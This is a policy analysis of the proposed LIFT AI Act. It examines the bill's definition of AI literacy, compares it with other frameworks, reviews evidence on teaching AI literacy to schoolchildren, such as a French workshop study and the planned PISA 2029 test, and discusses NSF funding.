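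CCIA's letter gives this worry some support. In it, CCIA asks Congress to strengthen minors' privacy protections and promote "digital literacy initiatives and voluntary parental tools" instead of passing rules that lead companies to collect more data. Casper lists Google as a member of CCIA. Google has therefore endorsed the LIFT AI Act, which would fund lessons, while belonging to a trade group that opposes the CHATBOT Act, which would regulate chatbots. This combination suits a company that sells a chatbot, but it does not prove that Google backs the LIFT AI Act in order to stop the CHATBOT Act.

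However, critics of the CHATBOT Act may still want rules rather than lessons alone. EFF objects that the bill would create a large store of teenagers' private conversations, which hackers and litigants would want, and that it would take decisions about AI in schoolwork away from families. EFF wants a privacy law that covers everyone. CDT objects that users whom a company mistakes for minors would have no way to appeal, but it supports the Youth AI Privacy Act, a separate bill that would limit what companies do with minors' data. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) rejects age verification and blanket bans but favors transparency and safeguards against documented harms.

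The CHATBOT Act would leave much of the work to parents, who would have to open the family account, choose the settings and read the conversations or alerts. The bill would have Congress's auditors report on how many parents do so, which suggests that the sponsors are unsure how many will. But companies would have to meet most of the duties on obscenity and suicide in the August substitute whether or not a parent was paying attention.

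The LIFT AI Act would not weaken a company's legal duties or stop states from adding new ones. Any shift of responsibility would be political, if lawmakers passed the easier bill and treated the problem as dealt with. There is little sign of this so far. The Senate committee that received both bills advanced the regulatory one first, and the House passed its online safety package within days of the Science Committee's vote on the LIFT AI Act. The risk is greater in the last weeks of this Congress, when a small grant program with few opponents is more likely to pass than contested rules for chatbots.

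## What does the bill mean by AI literacy?

The definition of AI literacy in S. 4414 includes four abilities: using AI effectively, interpreting its outputs critically, solving problems "in an AI-enabled world" and mitigating potential risks. NSF could make awards only for work on AI literacy, so the definition limits what the program could fund.

### The four abilities in the classroom

The bill gives no examples. The AILit framework for schools, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD and European Union, 2026), contains classroom tasks that fit most of the bill's definition. It sorts them into basic, intermediate and advanced levels without tying them to ages, but many of the basic tasks would suit young children and many of the advanced ones would suit teenagers.

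To practice using AI effectively, second graders could compare two versions of a request to a chatbot and work out why one got a more useful reply. A teenager could break a research project into steps, use AI to summarize sources and find commentaries, and develop the argument alone. But what counts as using AI "effectively" depends on the goal, which the bill doesn't specify. For example, a chatbot is an effective way to finish an essay but a poor way to learn to write one.

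A young child can start to interpret outputs critically by comparing an AI tool's solution to a math problem with the method the teacher taught. A teenager could check several AI-generated accounts of a historical event against primary sources, then argue for which one to use in a report. Accuracy is only part of the skill. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026) identifies eight grounds on which students judged AI-generated content, and includes judging whether an output suits a particular purpose and particular people as part of critical use. For example, a chatbot's list of restaurants could be correct but useless to a vegetarian tourist.

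Solving problems "in an AI-enabled world" is the vaguest of the four abilities because it does not require students to use AI. Almost any problem-solving would count, even fixing a bicycle by hand. First graders could practice this ability by discussing whether AI could help with problems such as predicting the weather or comforting a friend. Teenagers could design a system that uses local environmental data to warn people with asthma, then test and revise it.

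A seven-year-old could learn to mitigate risks by not telling a chatbot their home address. A sixteen-year-old could look through chatbot screenshots for features that may exist to keep people using the chatbot, such as streak counts and overly agreeable replies. The bill doesn't specify whose risks it means, so a course could cover only students' own privacy and safety, or it could also include the risk that a biased screening tool will reject a qualified job applicant.

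The bill applies "age-appropriate" to all four abilities but doesn't define it, so NSF would have to choose whether to set national standards or let others decide what suits each age. The U.S. Department of Education faced the same choice when it consulted on its own AI grant priority, and some people wanted national standards for children's AI literacy. According to its *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026), the department declined because it thought families and the people closest to students should decide.

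### From "safely and ethically" to "mitigate potential risks"

The definition in the 2024 bill, H.R. 9211, ended with the ability "to safely and ethically use AI". The 2025 and 2026 bills replace those words with "to mitigate potential risks" and leave the other three abilities unchanged.

The present definition still largely covers safety, since using AI safely is one way to mitigate risk, but it covers ethics less well. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay as original work is being dishonest, even if this is unlikely to harm anyone. The 2024 definition clearly covered such dishonesty, but the present one covers it only if a teacher or reviewer counts it as a risk.

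The new wording is broader in that "potential risks" can come from AI that other people use, whereas the 2024 phrase concerned only students' own use of AI. For example, a lesson on scammers who clone a relative's voice fits the present definition better than the old one.

The sponsors also removed two related passages from the 2024 bill's sense of Congress. One described AI literacy as a way to mitigate the ethical challenges of AI, and the other said that proficiency was becoming necessary "to be an engaged and informed citizen". The words "ethical" and "ethically" no longer appear in S. 4414. However, its list of permitted uses mentions "responsible use" of AI twice, up from once in 2024, so NSF could still fund lessons on cheating or on giving artists credit.

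No sponsor is known to have explained the change. The wording does not follow party lines. Republican Jay Obernolte's two bipartisan proposals kept the reference to safe and ethical use, and the Trump administration's Education Department added "ethical reasoning" to its own definition in April 2026.

### How other definitions compare

Much of the research on AI literacy starts from a 2020 paper by Duri Long and Brian Magerko, which *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education* (Gu and Ericson, 2025) calls the most influential framework in the field. Long and Magerko defined AI literacy as a set of competencies for evaluating AI technologies critically, communicating and collaborating with AI, and using it as a tool at home, online and at work, and they listed 17 of them. *Competency Model Approach to AI Literacy* (2021) gives examples such as distinguishing products that use AI from those that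 don't, and discussing how human, animal and machine intelligence differ.

The LIFT AI Act's definition resembles Long and Magerko's, but theirs includes evaluating "AI technologies", while the bill refers only to interpreting "outputs". A student could satisfy the bill's wording by learning to catch a chatbot's factual errors, without considering whether the school should use that chatbot.

The AI4K12 initiative, which produces guidelines for teaching schoolchildren about AI, takes a more technical approach. David Touretzky and colleagues set out its "Five Big Ideas" in 2019: computers perceive the world through sensors, represent it and reason about it, learn from data, have difficulty interacting naturally with people, and affect society in both good and bad ways. Four of the five concern how AI works. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) describes a related contrast between "black box"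 tools and "glass box" demonstrations that let students see a model's inner workings.

Both sets of ideas predate ChatGPT. *Generative AI Literacy* (2024) criticizes existing frameworks for not distinguishing AI that generates text or images from AI that makes predictions. The distinction affects teaching because students can check a chatbot's answer about history against a book but cannot look up whether a prediction about their own future is right.

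The AILit framework is more recent and much more detailed. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and the European Commission published a draft in May 2025 and the final version on June 18, 2026. More than 2,000 people commented on the draft, according to the launch announcement, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026). The final version has 19 competences in four groups: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. One competence is deciding whether to use AI for a task. In an advanced exercise, students list the steps of writing an essay and work out which ones require their own voice and reasoning.

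The Education Department adapted its definition of AI literacy from the AILit draft, which TeachAI's *Do Our Students Have the Knowledge and Skills that Matter* reproduces. The draft referred to AI's "benefits, risks, and ethical implications". The department's *Proposed Priority and Definitions* (2025) used almost the same two-sentence definition but left out "ethical". Some commenters asked for more on ethics and on AI's social and political effects, and one argued that people who could operate AI but lacked civic awareness and ethical reasoning would not support a strong American role in AI. The final definition, published in April 2026, includes civic awareness, ethical reasoning and "critical social inquiry". It applies to the department's own grant competitions, and only when officials choose to use it, so it would not bind NSF.

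The U.S. Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework*, from February 2026, focuses on work and generative AI. It has five content areas: understanding AI's principles, exploring its uses, directing it, evaluating its outputs and using it responsibly. Under this framework, workers do not need technical mastery, but they should know, for example, that AI can give confident but wrong answers.

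| Definition or framework | How AI works | Using AI | When not to use it | Effects on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT AI Act | Only as knowledge needed for the four abilities | "Effectively" | Not mentioned; could count as mitigating risk | Only as "potential risks" |
| Long and Magerko | Several competencies | As a tool and through collaboration | Not in the definition, but critical evaluation could lead there | Competency on ethical issues |
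| AI4K12 Five Big Ideas | Main subject | Not one of the five ideas | Not one of the five ideas | One of the five ideas |
| OECD and European Union (AILit) | Explaining, comparing and designing systems | Creative work and dividing up tasks | A competence of its own | Bias, energy use, influence on opinions, company interests |
| U.S. Department of Education | "Technical knowledge" | Engaging, creating, managing and designing | Not mentioned, but includes evaluating risks | Civic awareness and social inquiry |
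| U.S. Department of Labor | Basic principles | Main subject | Where human judgment is essential | Mostly misuse and rules at work |

The bill's definition covers how AI works in less depth than the other five, and it doesn't explicitly address when not to use AI. Its brevity is useful because NSF could fund a course based on any of the other definitions. The Education Department rejected some proposed additions to its own definition for a similar reason, saying they would make it cumbersome and less flexible.

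### Skilled use or "critical AI literacy"?

Gu and Ericson reviewed 124 studies and found that the term "AI literacy" covered both kindergartners interacting with social robots and undergraduates practicing chatbot prompts. In some studies, literacy meant practical skill, and in others it meant the ability to question AI and its place in society. Advocates of this "critical AI literacy" want students to learn about bias, labor and corporate power, and to see refusing to use AI as a legitimate choice.

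Supporters of the LIFT AI Act have often stressed using AI skillfully at work. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*, Lucas presented the 2024 bill as preparing students "for careers in AI-powered industries". There is a good practical argument for this view, since most students will encounter AI at work whatever they think of the companies that make it, and those who use it badly may lose out. The Education Department made a similar argument to commenters who wanted AI kept out of classrooms, some of whom thought children should master basic academic skills first. It replied that young people must learn to use AI effectively to compete in a changing technical workforce.

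Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, argue that this kind of teaching produces careful consumers of AI who have no say in how it develops. They examined four frameworks, including AILit and the Labor Department's, and found no substantive treatment of the politics of training data or of how people could help govern AI. Their argument draws on Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator who objected to teaching that treats students as passive recipients of knowledge. Lund and Teel accept that students need to recognize AI's errors, protect their privacy and avoid relying too much on AI, but they would add lessons on the economics of AI development, how governments regulate AI, and whose knowledge the training data leaves out.

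Their criticism applies well to the Labor Department's framework. A guide from the law firm Fisher Phillips, *Labor Department Shows Employers How to Boost AI Literacy for Workers*, notes that the framework does not discuss worker protections or safeguards against discrimination. A worker could learn to get good results from a scheduling tool without learning what to do if the tool assigns shifts unfairly.

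The criticism is less convincing against the final version of AILit. Lund and Teel cite a 2025 source for the framework, so they may have been judging the draft. In the final version, advanced students analyze how companies may build AI to serve particular interests, and research how data centers affect different communities. Rostan writes in *Your AILit Framework is Here!* that students should know AI systems reflect labor practices, among other things. But the framework covers evaluating and redesigning AI systems in far more depth than changing the laws that govern them, so Lund and Teel's point about governance still partly applies.

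Lund and Teel also think the gap reflects the interests of the institutions that write AI literacy curricula, which they say are typically the ones that create AI. Their four examples are weak evidence for this, because they come from governments, international bodies and a university.

The LIFT AI Act's wording partly supports each side. Its nonbinding sense of Congress refers to an "AI-ready workforce" and to economic competition, which favors the focus on work. But the definition doesn't mention jobs or employers, and its phrase "AI-enabled world" includes elections and hospitals as well as offices.

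Advocates of critical literacy could rely on the phrases "critically interpret outputs" and "mitigate potential risks". Bias fits easily under both, and job losses could count as a risk. Corporate power is harder to include, because a lesson on how a few companies control the most widely used AI systems would qualify only if NSF and its reviewers accepted that control as a risk. The pay of workers who label training data is even harder to include, because the people affected are neither the students nor the users of the product.

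A student who can use AI effectively but chooses not to can still meet the bill's definition of AI literacy. A course that taught only avoidance would not qualify, because students would not learn to use AI effectively.

Suppose two high school teachers each give a lesson on software that ranks job applicants. One shows students how to write a résumé that the software will rank highly. The other has students test whether it ranks equally qualified people differently, then debate whether employers should use it. Under the bill's definition, the first lesson counts as solving a problem in an AI-enabled world, and the second as interpreting outputs and mitigating risks. NSF could fund either lesson, and the definition gives reviewers no reason to prefer one.

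### Which skills will last?

The bill's advice to focus on lasting skills was blunter in 2024, when it included a warning that current best practices for learning AI literacy may not apply in the future. That warning has since been dropped.

In early 2023, popular chatbots often got long multiplication wrong. Suppose a lesson from that time has students ask a chatbot to multiply two four-digit numbers, check the result on a calculator and find a mistake. They conclude that nobody should trust a chatbot with math. A class that repeats the exercise in 2026 will probably get the right answer, so the lesson fails and may even teach students that they can stop checking.

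A lesson can stay useful for longer if it doesn't depend on the AI making a mistake. In one AILit task, students design a model of a geometric garden and compare the dimensions that AI suggests with their own calculations. If a student measures the plot incorrectly and types in the wrong width, the garden won't fit even though the chatbot's arithmetic is correct. To notice the problem, the student needs a rough idea of the right answer and the habit of checking the original measurements. Those skills remain useful even as chatbots get better at arithmetic.

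Frameworks, like lessons, can become outdated. One of the Five Big Ideas from 2019 is that making AI interact with people is "a substantial challenge" for developers, which is less obvious to a child who has grown up talking to chatbots. AILit's basic level teaches that AI lacks "authentic context or understanding", but researchers and philosophers disagree about whether that is true even of today's AI. The Labor Department's advice on structuring prompts may become less useful as AI gets better at working out what people want.

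Knowing how AI works is not enough either, because the technology changes. Gu and Ericson point out that "AI" mostly meant search algorithms in the 1950s, expert systems in the 1980s and machine learning in the 2000s, before it came to mean large language models. A student who learned in 1985 how expert systems follow hand-written rules would have understood little about a modern chatbot. The more general idea that a system trained on data will reflect that data is more likely to last.

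The safest skills to teach may be ones that don't assume AI is bad at any particular task. They include checking a claim against a source that doesn't rely on the same AI, asking who made a tool and what they gain from it, and deciding which parts of a task to do unaided in order to learn. Ordinary school subjects belong on the list too, because a student who knows nothing about the Civil War will struggle to judge any account of it.

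Some of this gets harder as AI improves, because a student's own judgment is a weak check on a system that is usually more accurate than the student. Knowing when the stakes justify asking an expert then becomes more important than spotting errors. The Labor Department's framework similarly advises workers to apply more scrutiny in higher-stakes settings and to stay accountable for what they produce with AI.

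The Labor Department's framework also offers a different solution to the problem. It warns against a fixed curriculum and recommends short modules that instructors can replace as tools change. Regular updates would help with lessons about particular products, but someone has to write them and retrain teachers. The LIFT AI Act does not require anyone to maintain a course after the NSF award that paid for it ends.

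## Does teaching AI literacy to children work, and can it be measured?

Short lessons can change how students use a chatbot, at least for a few days. It is much less clear whether the change lasts or carries over to other subjects, partly because many studies measure skill by asking students to rate themselves, and these ratings can be a poor guide to what students do.

Much of the research on AI in schools is about AI as a teaching tool, such as a chatbot that tutors students in algebra. The LIFT AI Act would mainly fund teaching about AI itself. A good algebra chatbot could raise math scores without teaching students anything about AI, so evidence that such tools work is not evidence that AI literacy lessons work.

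### What reviews of the research have found

The most relevant review is a meta-analysis, which averages the results of separate studies. *The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026) covers 16 articles on AI classes for schoolchildren and reports an average effect on AI literacy of 0.892 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely students' scores spread). If scores follow a bell curve, an average student who took an AI class would outscore about 81% of students who had not. The confidence interval runs from 0.548 to 1.236, and even the low end would be a large gain for a school program.

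This is probably partly because students start with little knowledge of AI. Someone who has never heard of training data can learn what it is in an afternoon, and a test on it straight afterward will show a big improvement. Reading scores are harder to raise because students have already been learning to read for years.

The meta-analysis found no significant differences by school level, year or type of publication, and concluded that AI classes have consistently positive effects across different contexts. That conclusion is too strong, because dividing 16 articles among elementary, middle and high schools leaves only a few in each group, so even a substantial difference could go unnoticed.

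The average may also be too high because of publication bias. Researchers are less likely to write up a trial that found no effect, and journals are less likely to publish it. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* examined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe publication bias and extreme differences between studies. Sawchuk (2026), in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, reports on a review that judged the favorable meta-analyses of AI in education to be fatally flawed. These warnings mostly concern AI as a teaching tool, but researchers who study AI literacy lessons have the same incentives to publish successes.

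A stricter approach is to count only studies that can show cause and effect. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, searched a collection of more than 800 papers and found 20 with strong causal evidence. None of the 20 was a high-quality study of K-12 students in the US. Much of the research in the collection involved adults or took place abroad, and some experiments lasted only 20 minutes. By the end of June 2026 the collection had grown to 1,686 papers, and Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) identified 32 more strong causal studies. Both reviews looked at the effects of AI tools, so most of this evidence doesn't address the question the LIFT AI Act raises, which is whether teaching AI literacy to children works.

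Research on AI literacy has also shifted toward older students. Gu and Ericson found that K-12 studies rose steadily, but studies of college students rose much faster, driven by courses on using generative AI. College courses are easier to study because researchers can often study the students they teach and don't need consent from parents. However, results from college students may not apply to seventh graders.

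### A two-hour workshop in a French school

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* that school studies of AI literacy lessons are often exploratory, small or without a comparison group. Without a comparison group, researchers cannot tell how much students learned from the lessons and how much from using chatbots at home.

Clerc and colleagues included a comparison group in their own study of 116 students, aged 13 to 15, at a French middle school. Some classes attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong or incomplete, while other classes had no workshop. In small groups, the workshop students also practiced predicting whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, trying it, and revising it if the answer fell short. None of the practice used the science problems that came later.

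Two days later, students in both groups had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of the prompts left out something the chatbot needed, as if a student had asked why an object floats without naming the object. The researchers did not tell the students this. Students could use the suggested prompt or write their own. They then judged the chatbot's answer, asked a follow-up question if necessary, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

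| Result | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The clearest change was that the workshop students asked follow-up questions about twice as often as the other students, a difference of 0.80 standard deviations. The gap in final scores was much smaller, at about 0.3 standard deviations when calculated from the published averages and spreads. Both groups did fairly poorly for students who had a chatbot to help them.

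It is harder to tell whether the workshop made students more discerning or just more suspicious. A discerning student rejects incomplete prompts and keeps complete ones. The workshop students rejected more of the incomplete prompts, but their lead on a combined measure of telling the two kinds apart was small enough to be due to chance.

Other results suggest that they did gain some discernment. They judged the chatbot's answers more accurately than the comparison group did, and they could rewrite a complete prompt without doing worse on the problem. Students in the comparison group scored about four points lower, out of 20, on problems where they replaced a complete prompt than on problems where they kept it. Telling students to distrust the prompts they are given could therefore do harm unless they also learn to write better ones.

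The study has several weaknesses. The researchers assigned classes by school timetable rather than at random, so one group may have been better at science from the start. Roughly a quarter of the students who attended the workshop (27) missed the test, and if they were weaker or less motivated, leaving them out would have raised the workshop group's average. The researchers also analyzed the students as if they were independent of each other, although classmates share teachers and influence one another. This tends to make small differences look more certain than they are, and the difference in final scores was only just statistically significant.

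A test after two days also cannot show whether students keep the habit. The students mostly used GPT-4o mini, which is now an old model. A newer chatbot may respond to an incomplete prompt with a question about the missing information. Spotting incomplete prompts would then matter less, although students would still need to judge the answers.

Clerc and colleagues cite a less encouraging result from a 2025 paper by Puppart and Aru, which found that a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. The two findings are compatible, because students can often see that a vague reply hasn't addressed the question, but a wrong reply may look complete. Catching the error takes some knowledge of the subject or the habit of checking another source, and two hours is little time to teach either. The French workshop did not try to teach students to verify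 facts with outside sources.

### Self-ratings, knowledge tests and performance tests

Researchers measure AI literacy in several ways, and the choice can decide whether a course appears to work.

The cheapest way to measure AI literacy is to have students rate themselves on a self-report scale. Students in the French study, for example, answered questions about whether they knew the limits of ChatGPT and whether they considered its answers reliable. Such questions are a reasonable way to learn about attitudes but work less well for skills, because a student who doesn't know ChatGPT's limits may not realize it.

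A knowledge test has right and wrong answers, so it is hard to bluff. For *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel wrote one with 25 multiple-choice questions on where companies use AI, how it works, how to use it well and what the rules are. A typical question for children might be which information a video app uses to choose its recommendations. A student could pass such a test and still copy a chatbot's answer without reading it.

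A performance test gives students a task and records what they do, as the French study did when it offered them incomplete prompts. This comes closest to the LIFT AI Act's definition of AI literacy, which is mostly about abilities, but it takes more work to design and grade. Clerc and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade the final answers. They first checked its grades on about a tenth of the answers and found that it agreed with human graders about as well as the human graders agreed with each other.

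In the French study, students' self-ratings were almost unrelated to their performance. The correlation between their scores on the AI questionnaire and their final scores on the science problems was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For a broader questionnaire about how students monitor their own thinking, the correlation was 0.04. Neither questionnaire reliably predicted which students would reject an incomplete prompt or ask a follow-up question.

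This may be partly because nobody had formally validated the questionnaire on AI for this age group. An earlier study by some of the same researchers did find that students who rated themselves as better at managing their own thinking, or who were more critical of AI, were more likely to behave in ways associated with good answers. Self-ratings are therefore sometimes useful, but they are too unreliable for a program to depend on.

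The workshop hardly changed students' answers to the AI questionnaire, so an evaluator who used only that questionnaire would have concluded that the workshop achieved very little. The opposite mistake is probably more common. A lively lesson can make students feel confident without making them more skilled, and the questionnaire would then wrongly suggest that the lesson had worked.

People also underestimate how much they will use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33% of a set of tasks but used it for 47%. On easy tasks, they predicted 20% and used it for 38%. The researchers found no evidence that AI saved them time or effort. A survey that asks students whether they would use a chatbot for their homework could also underestimate their use, especially if they suspect that the "right" answer is no.

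### The PISA 2029 test

The largest planned test of AI literacy is part of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), the OECD's test of 15-year-olds in reading, math and science. The 2029 round will add a section on media and AI literacy. ACER, an Australian research organization, will run the round in more than 90 countries and economies. A field trial will take place in 2028, according to The Educator's *World’s biggest education test to assess students on AI literacy*. PISA's 2025 results came out in September 2026, so on a similar schedule the 2029 results would arrive in 2030.

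Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*, set out a first draft of what the new section will cover. It has five areas, each with sample tasks:

- acting ethically and responsibly, such as choosing the situations in which to use a chatbot
- using digital tools, such as changing an account's privacy settings
- analyzing and evaluating, such as deciding whether an image is AI-generated and explaining why
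- taking part and working with others, such as advising a relative on which uses of AI are risky
- creating, such as editing an image to make a meme.

Many tasks will be short, with multiple-choice or brief written answers. In the longer ones, students will have a simulated computer and more freedom to decide what to do. In the draft's main example, a student plays a journalist whose manager sends a link to a trending news story. The student opens the story in a simulated browser, searches for other sources, and looks into who wrote them and why. The student reports whether the story is accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate, with links to the supporting evidence.

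The longer tasks are the more promising part of the design. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues acknowledge that the option students choose in an abstract situation may not match what they would really do. The sample question on when to use a chatbot has this weakness. The journalist task avoids it by recording which pages students open and what evidence they send back.

But the journalist task is mostly about media literacy. Students use AI only in a possible extra step, where they make a picture or polish a caption for a social media post with a simulated AI system. A student who reads and searches well could do well on the task without knowing anything about chatbots. If PISA combines all the tasks into one score, that score will be an imprecise measure of AI literacy.

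Some of the tasks may also become outdated. By 2029, it may be impossible to tell an AI-generated image from a photograph by looking at it. A student who admits to being unsure would then be more literate than one who confidently points to a strange-looking hand as evidence. The draft also includes tasks on tracing where an image came from, which should remain a useful skill for longer.

Students taking PISA will report what teaching they have had on media and AI, so researchers will be able to compare those who had more with those who had less. The results will not show whether any particular course works, because schools that already teach AI literacy may have more money or better-prepared students. PISA also tests only a sample of students in each country, so teachers can't use it to see how a class is doing.

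Another international test, the International Computer and Information Literacy Study, will include AI-related tasks slightly sooner, in 2028, according to IEA (2025), the association that runs it. The test is for 13- and 14-year-olds, and the AI-related tasks will be in a part that was optional for countries in 2023 but will be compulsory in 2028. The European Commission expects the results to show how well these students can use, understand and critically assess AI tools.

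### Do people who know more about AI use it better?

The LIFT AI Act assumes that people who understand AI will use it more effectively. Many people also assume that those who understand AI will use it more. In an online survey by Tully and colleagues, 64% of 301 adults predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

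People who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. In one experiment, 234 US undergraduates with an average age of 19 took the 25-question test. They then saw an essay by ChatGPT and rated how far they would use such a tool for four writing assignments, from not at all (1) to submitting its work unchanged (5). For every ten additional correct answers on the test, the rating was about half a point lower on average. Students with lower test scores were also more likely to say they would use the tool at all.

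Tully and colleagues found the same pattern in four surveys of adults, with between 401 and 1,099 participants each. It held for reported use of AI over the previous six months and for preferring AI to a human on a range of tasks. The researchers think people who know less about AI are more drawn to it because they are more likely to see it as magical. Someone who doesn't know how a chatbot works may be amazed that it can write a love poem, while someone who knows that it learned patterns from a huge amount of text is less impressed. In one survey, the more knowledgeable participants thought AI was more capable and feared it less, but were still less interested in using it.

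In the last experiment, however, which had 1,006 participants, the pattern depended on the task. People who knew less about AI were keener to use it for tasks that seem to need human qualities such as emotion or a sense of humor, while people who knew more were keener to use it for tasks that don't, such as calculation. This could be a sign of good judgment, if knowledgeable people prefer AI where they have reason to think it works well. But the study measured willingness to use AI, not the quality of the results, so it doesn't show whether AI-literate people use AI better.

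It also doesn't show that lessons would put students off AI, because the researchers compared people who already differed in knowledge rather than teaching anyone. Even if lessons did put students off, they could still meet the bill's definition.

All of this evidence comes from adults, except that the surveys in an international comparison included some 16- and 17-year-olds. The undergraduates are a reasonable guide to high school seniors, who write similar essays and face similar temptations, but a poor guide to nine-year-olds, who may know very little about how any technology works and use whatever a parent or teacher provides. The attitudes may also have changed since the researchers submitted the paper in May 2024, when chatbots were newer and less capable.

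The French study has some of the most direct evidence for younger students. Students who were better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones got higher final scores. Among workshop students who had accepted an incomplete prompt, those who asked follow-up questions more often scored about five points higher out of 20 on their answers. The comparison group showed no such pattern, perhaps because students who had never practiced asked less useful questions. These are correlations, and stronger science students may have been better at all of these tasks.

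*LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of generative AI in math learning, found that none of its included studies had assessed students' AI literacy beforehand. Researchers therefore cannot use those studies to check whether AI-literate students learn more math from a chatbot.

The latest PISA results don't fill this gap either. OECD's *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use reading skills and learning* (2026) says that students who do not use AI tend to perform better. This might mean that AI holds students back, that struggling students turn to it for help, or both. Andreas Schleicher, who heads PISA, argues that AI literacy can help students use AI more effectively, but the 2025 round did not include the new test that could help check this.

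People who perform well with AI may still be poor judges of their own work. Fernandes and colleagues (2026), cited in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), describe a disconnect between how well people perform with AI and how accurately they assess that performance. Schools therefore have a reason to test whether students can tell when an AI-assisted answer is good, as well as whether they can produce one. A course that taught only better prompting might improve students' essays without helping them spot a bad one.

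### Does training teachers help their students?

Two of the bill's seven permitted uses are for training educators. The reasoning is that teachers who learn about AI will teach it better, and their students will become more AI-literate. But any of these steps can fail. A teacher may enjoy a workshop but have no time in the school year for the new lessons, or may teach them without the students learning much.

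Training providers usually measure what is easiest to measure, such as how many teachers attended and whether they felt more confident afterward. Students' self-ratings matched their behavior poorly in the French study, so teachers' confidence is weak evidence of good teaching.

The best available evidence on educators is about AI tools rather than AI literacy training. Fesler and colleagues report that automated feedback can improve human tutors' work and their students' results, especially when the tutors are inexperienced or have low ratings. They also found that teachers who used AI to plan lessons spent less time planning, with no loss of quality. The tutoring research is encouraging because it covers effects on students as well as tutors. But an AI system that comments on every tutoring session is very different from a one-day course on how chatbots work. Also, only four of the 32 newer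 studies that Walker and colleagues identified were about tools for educators.

The French study tested a workshop for students, not a program to prepare teachers to give it, so it doesn't settle the matter. The researchers have published their slides and a script, so a follow-up could compare three groups of teachers: one given the script alone, one given the script and a day of training, and one carrying on as usual. If students in the first two groups did equally well, schools could save the cost of the training day.

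### Which gaps could the bill fill?

Langreo (2026), in *We Need Research on AI in Schools. The Feds Should Fund It*, covers an October 2026 report that calls for federal funding of research on AI in schools. Educators say more research would help schools make better decisions about using AI in classrooms.

The LIFT AI Act could meet only part of this demand. Its awards are for AI literacy, so they could fund a study of whether students learn to question a chatbot, but not one of whether a chatbot improves their algebra. The bill would therefore do little to help a school choose tutoring software. It lets NSF's director add other activities, but these must also serve the awards' purpose.

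The bill fits the gaps in AI literacy research fairly well. The field most needs larger trials that assign students or classes at random. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 350 students to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as small as the one in the French students' final scores. It needs considerably more if researchers assign whole classes, as schools usually prefer. A trial of this size is expensive for a university department to fund itself, but a federal grant could easily cover it. The bill requires awards to support "research activities", which would allow such trials.

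Trials also need delayed tests to find out whether the skills last, and a common design makes these difficult. In the hypothetical award described earlier, half the schools teach the unit in the fall and half in the spring, which is fair because every student gets it. But once the spring schools have taught the unit, the researchers have no untaught students to compare with the fall students. To measure whether the skills last a year, they would have to ask some schools to wait longer, perhaps in return for free training or materials. NSF could make a delayed test a condition of an award, though the bill doesn't require this.

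The bill's support for assessment tools may be its most useful contribution. Researchers who use different questionnaires cannot easily compare their results, and a teacher cannot use a PISA score that arrives years later and describes a whole country. A free performance test that takes one class period would help both. It could give students a short chatbot answer with a missing step or a false claim and record whether they notice and what they do next. As with a curriculum, someone would have to keep the examples up to date after the award ended.

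Teacher training could benefit too, if NSF chose to fund studies that measure students' skills and not only teachers' opinions. The bill doesn't require this. An applicant could meet every condition in it by proposing a training course, counting attendees and reporting that they felt more confident. The main safeguard is merit review, since reviewers could mark down a proposal with such a weak evaluation. They would be more likely to if NSF's call for proposals asked for evidence of what students can do.

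## What would the bill add to existing programs, and is there money for it?

The LIFT AI Act would give NSF almost no new legal power, and no money. NSF has funded school curricula and teacher training for decades, and a 2020 law already directs it to improve the teaching of AI in schools. Money is the harder problem, because Congress cut NSF's education budget by a fifth for 2026 and the White House wants to cut what remains by more than half in 2027.

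### What NSF can already fund

Section 5401 of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 requires NSF to use its existing programs to improve the teaching of AI in K-12 schools, colleges and informal settings. The LIFT AI Act would allow NSF to make awards but not require it to. Under the 2020 law, NSF could already publish a call for AI literacy projects that covers nearly all the uses the bill permits.

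The closest existing program is Computer Science for All, through which NSF funds research on teaching computing in schools, as a 2017 law directed it to do. According to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), the program aims to prepare high school teachers to teach computer science, help teachers of younger children include computing in other lessons, and help districts plan what students learn from one grade to the next. An AI literacy program would probably be very similar.

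In fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, the program funded 26 new projects serving 15 states and the District of Columbia. Five of the projects serve New York. Among the home states of the LIFT AI Act's four lead sponsors, only California has any of these projects.

NSF hired RTI International, a research organization, to study the outcomes of 73 projects from the program's first three years. The projects had served at least 11,015 educators and 224,697 students. Teams from 28 of the projects reported that schools were still using the courses and materials after the grant ended. That is a reasonable record for grant-funded curricula, but it suggests that many LIFT AI projects would have little lasting effect in classrooms. NSF calls the program successful based on measures like these, which count participants and publications but don't assess what students learned.

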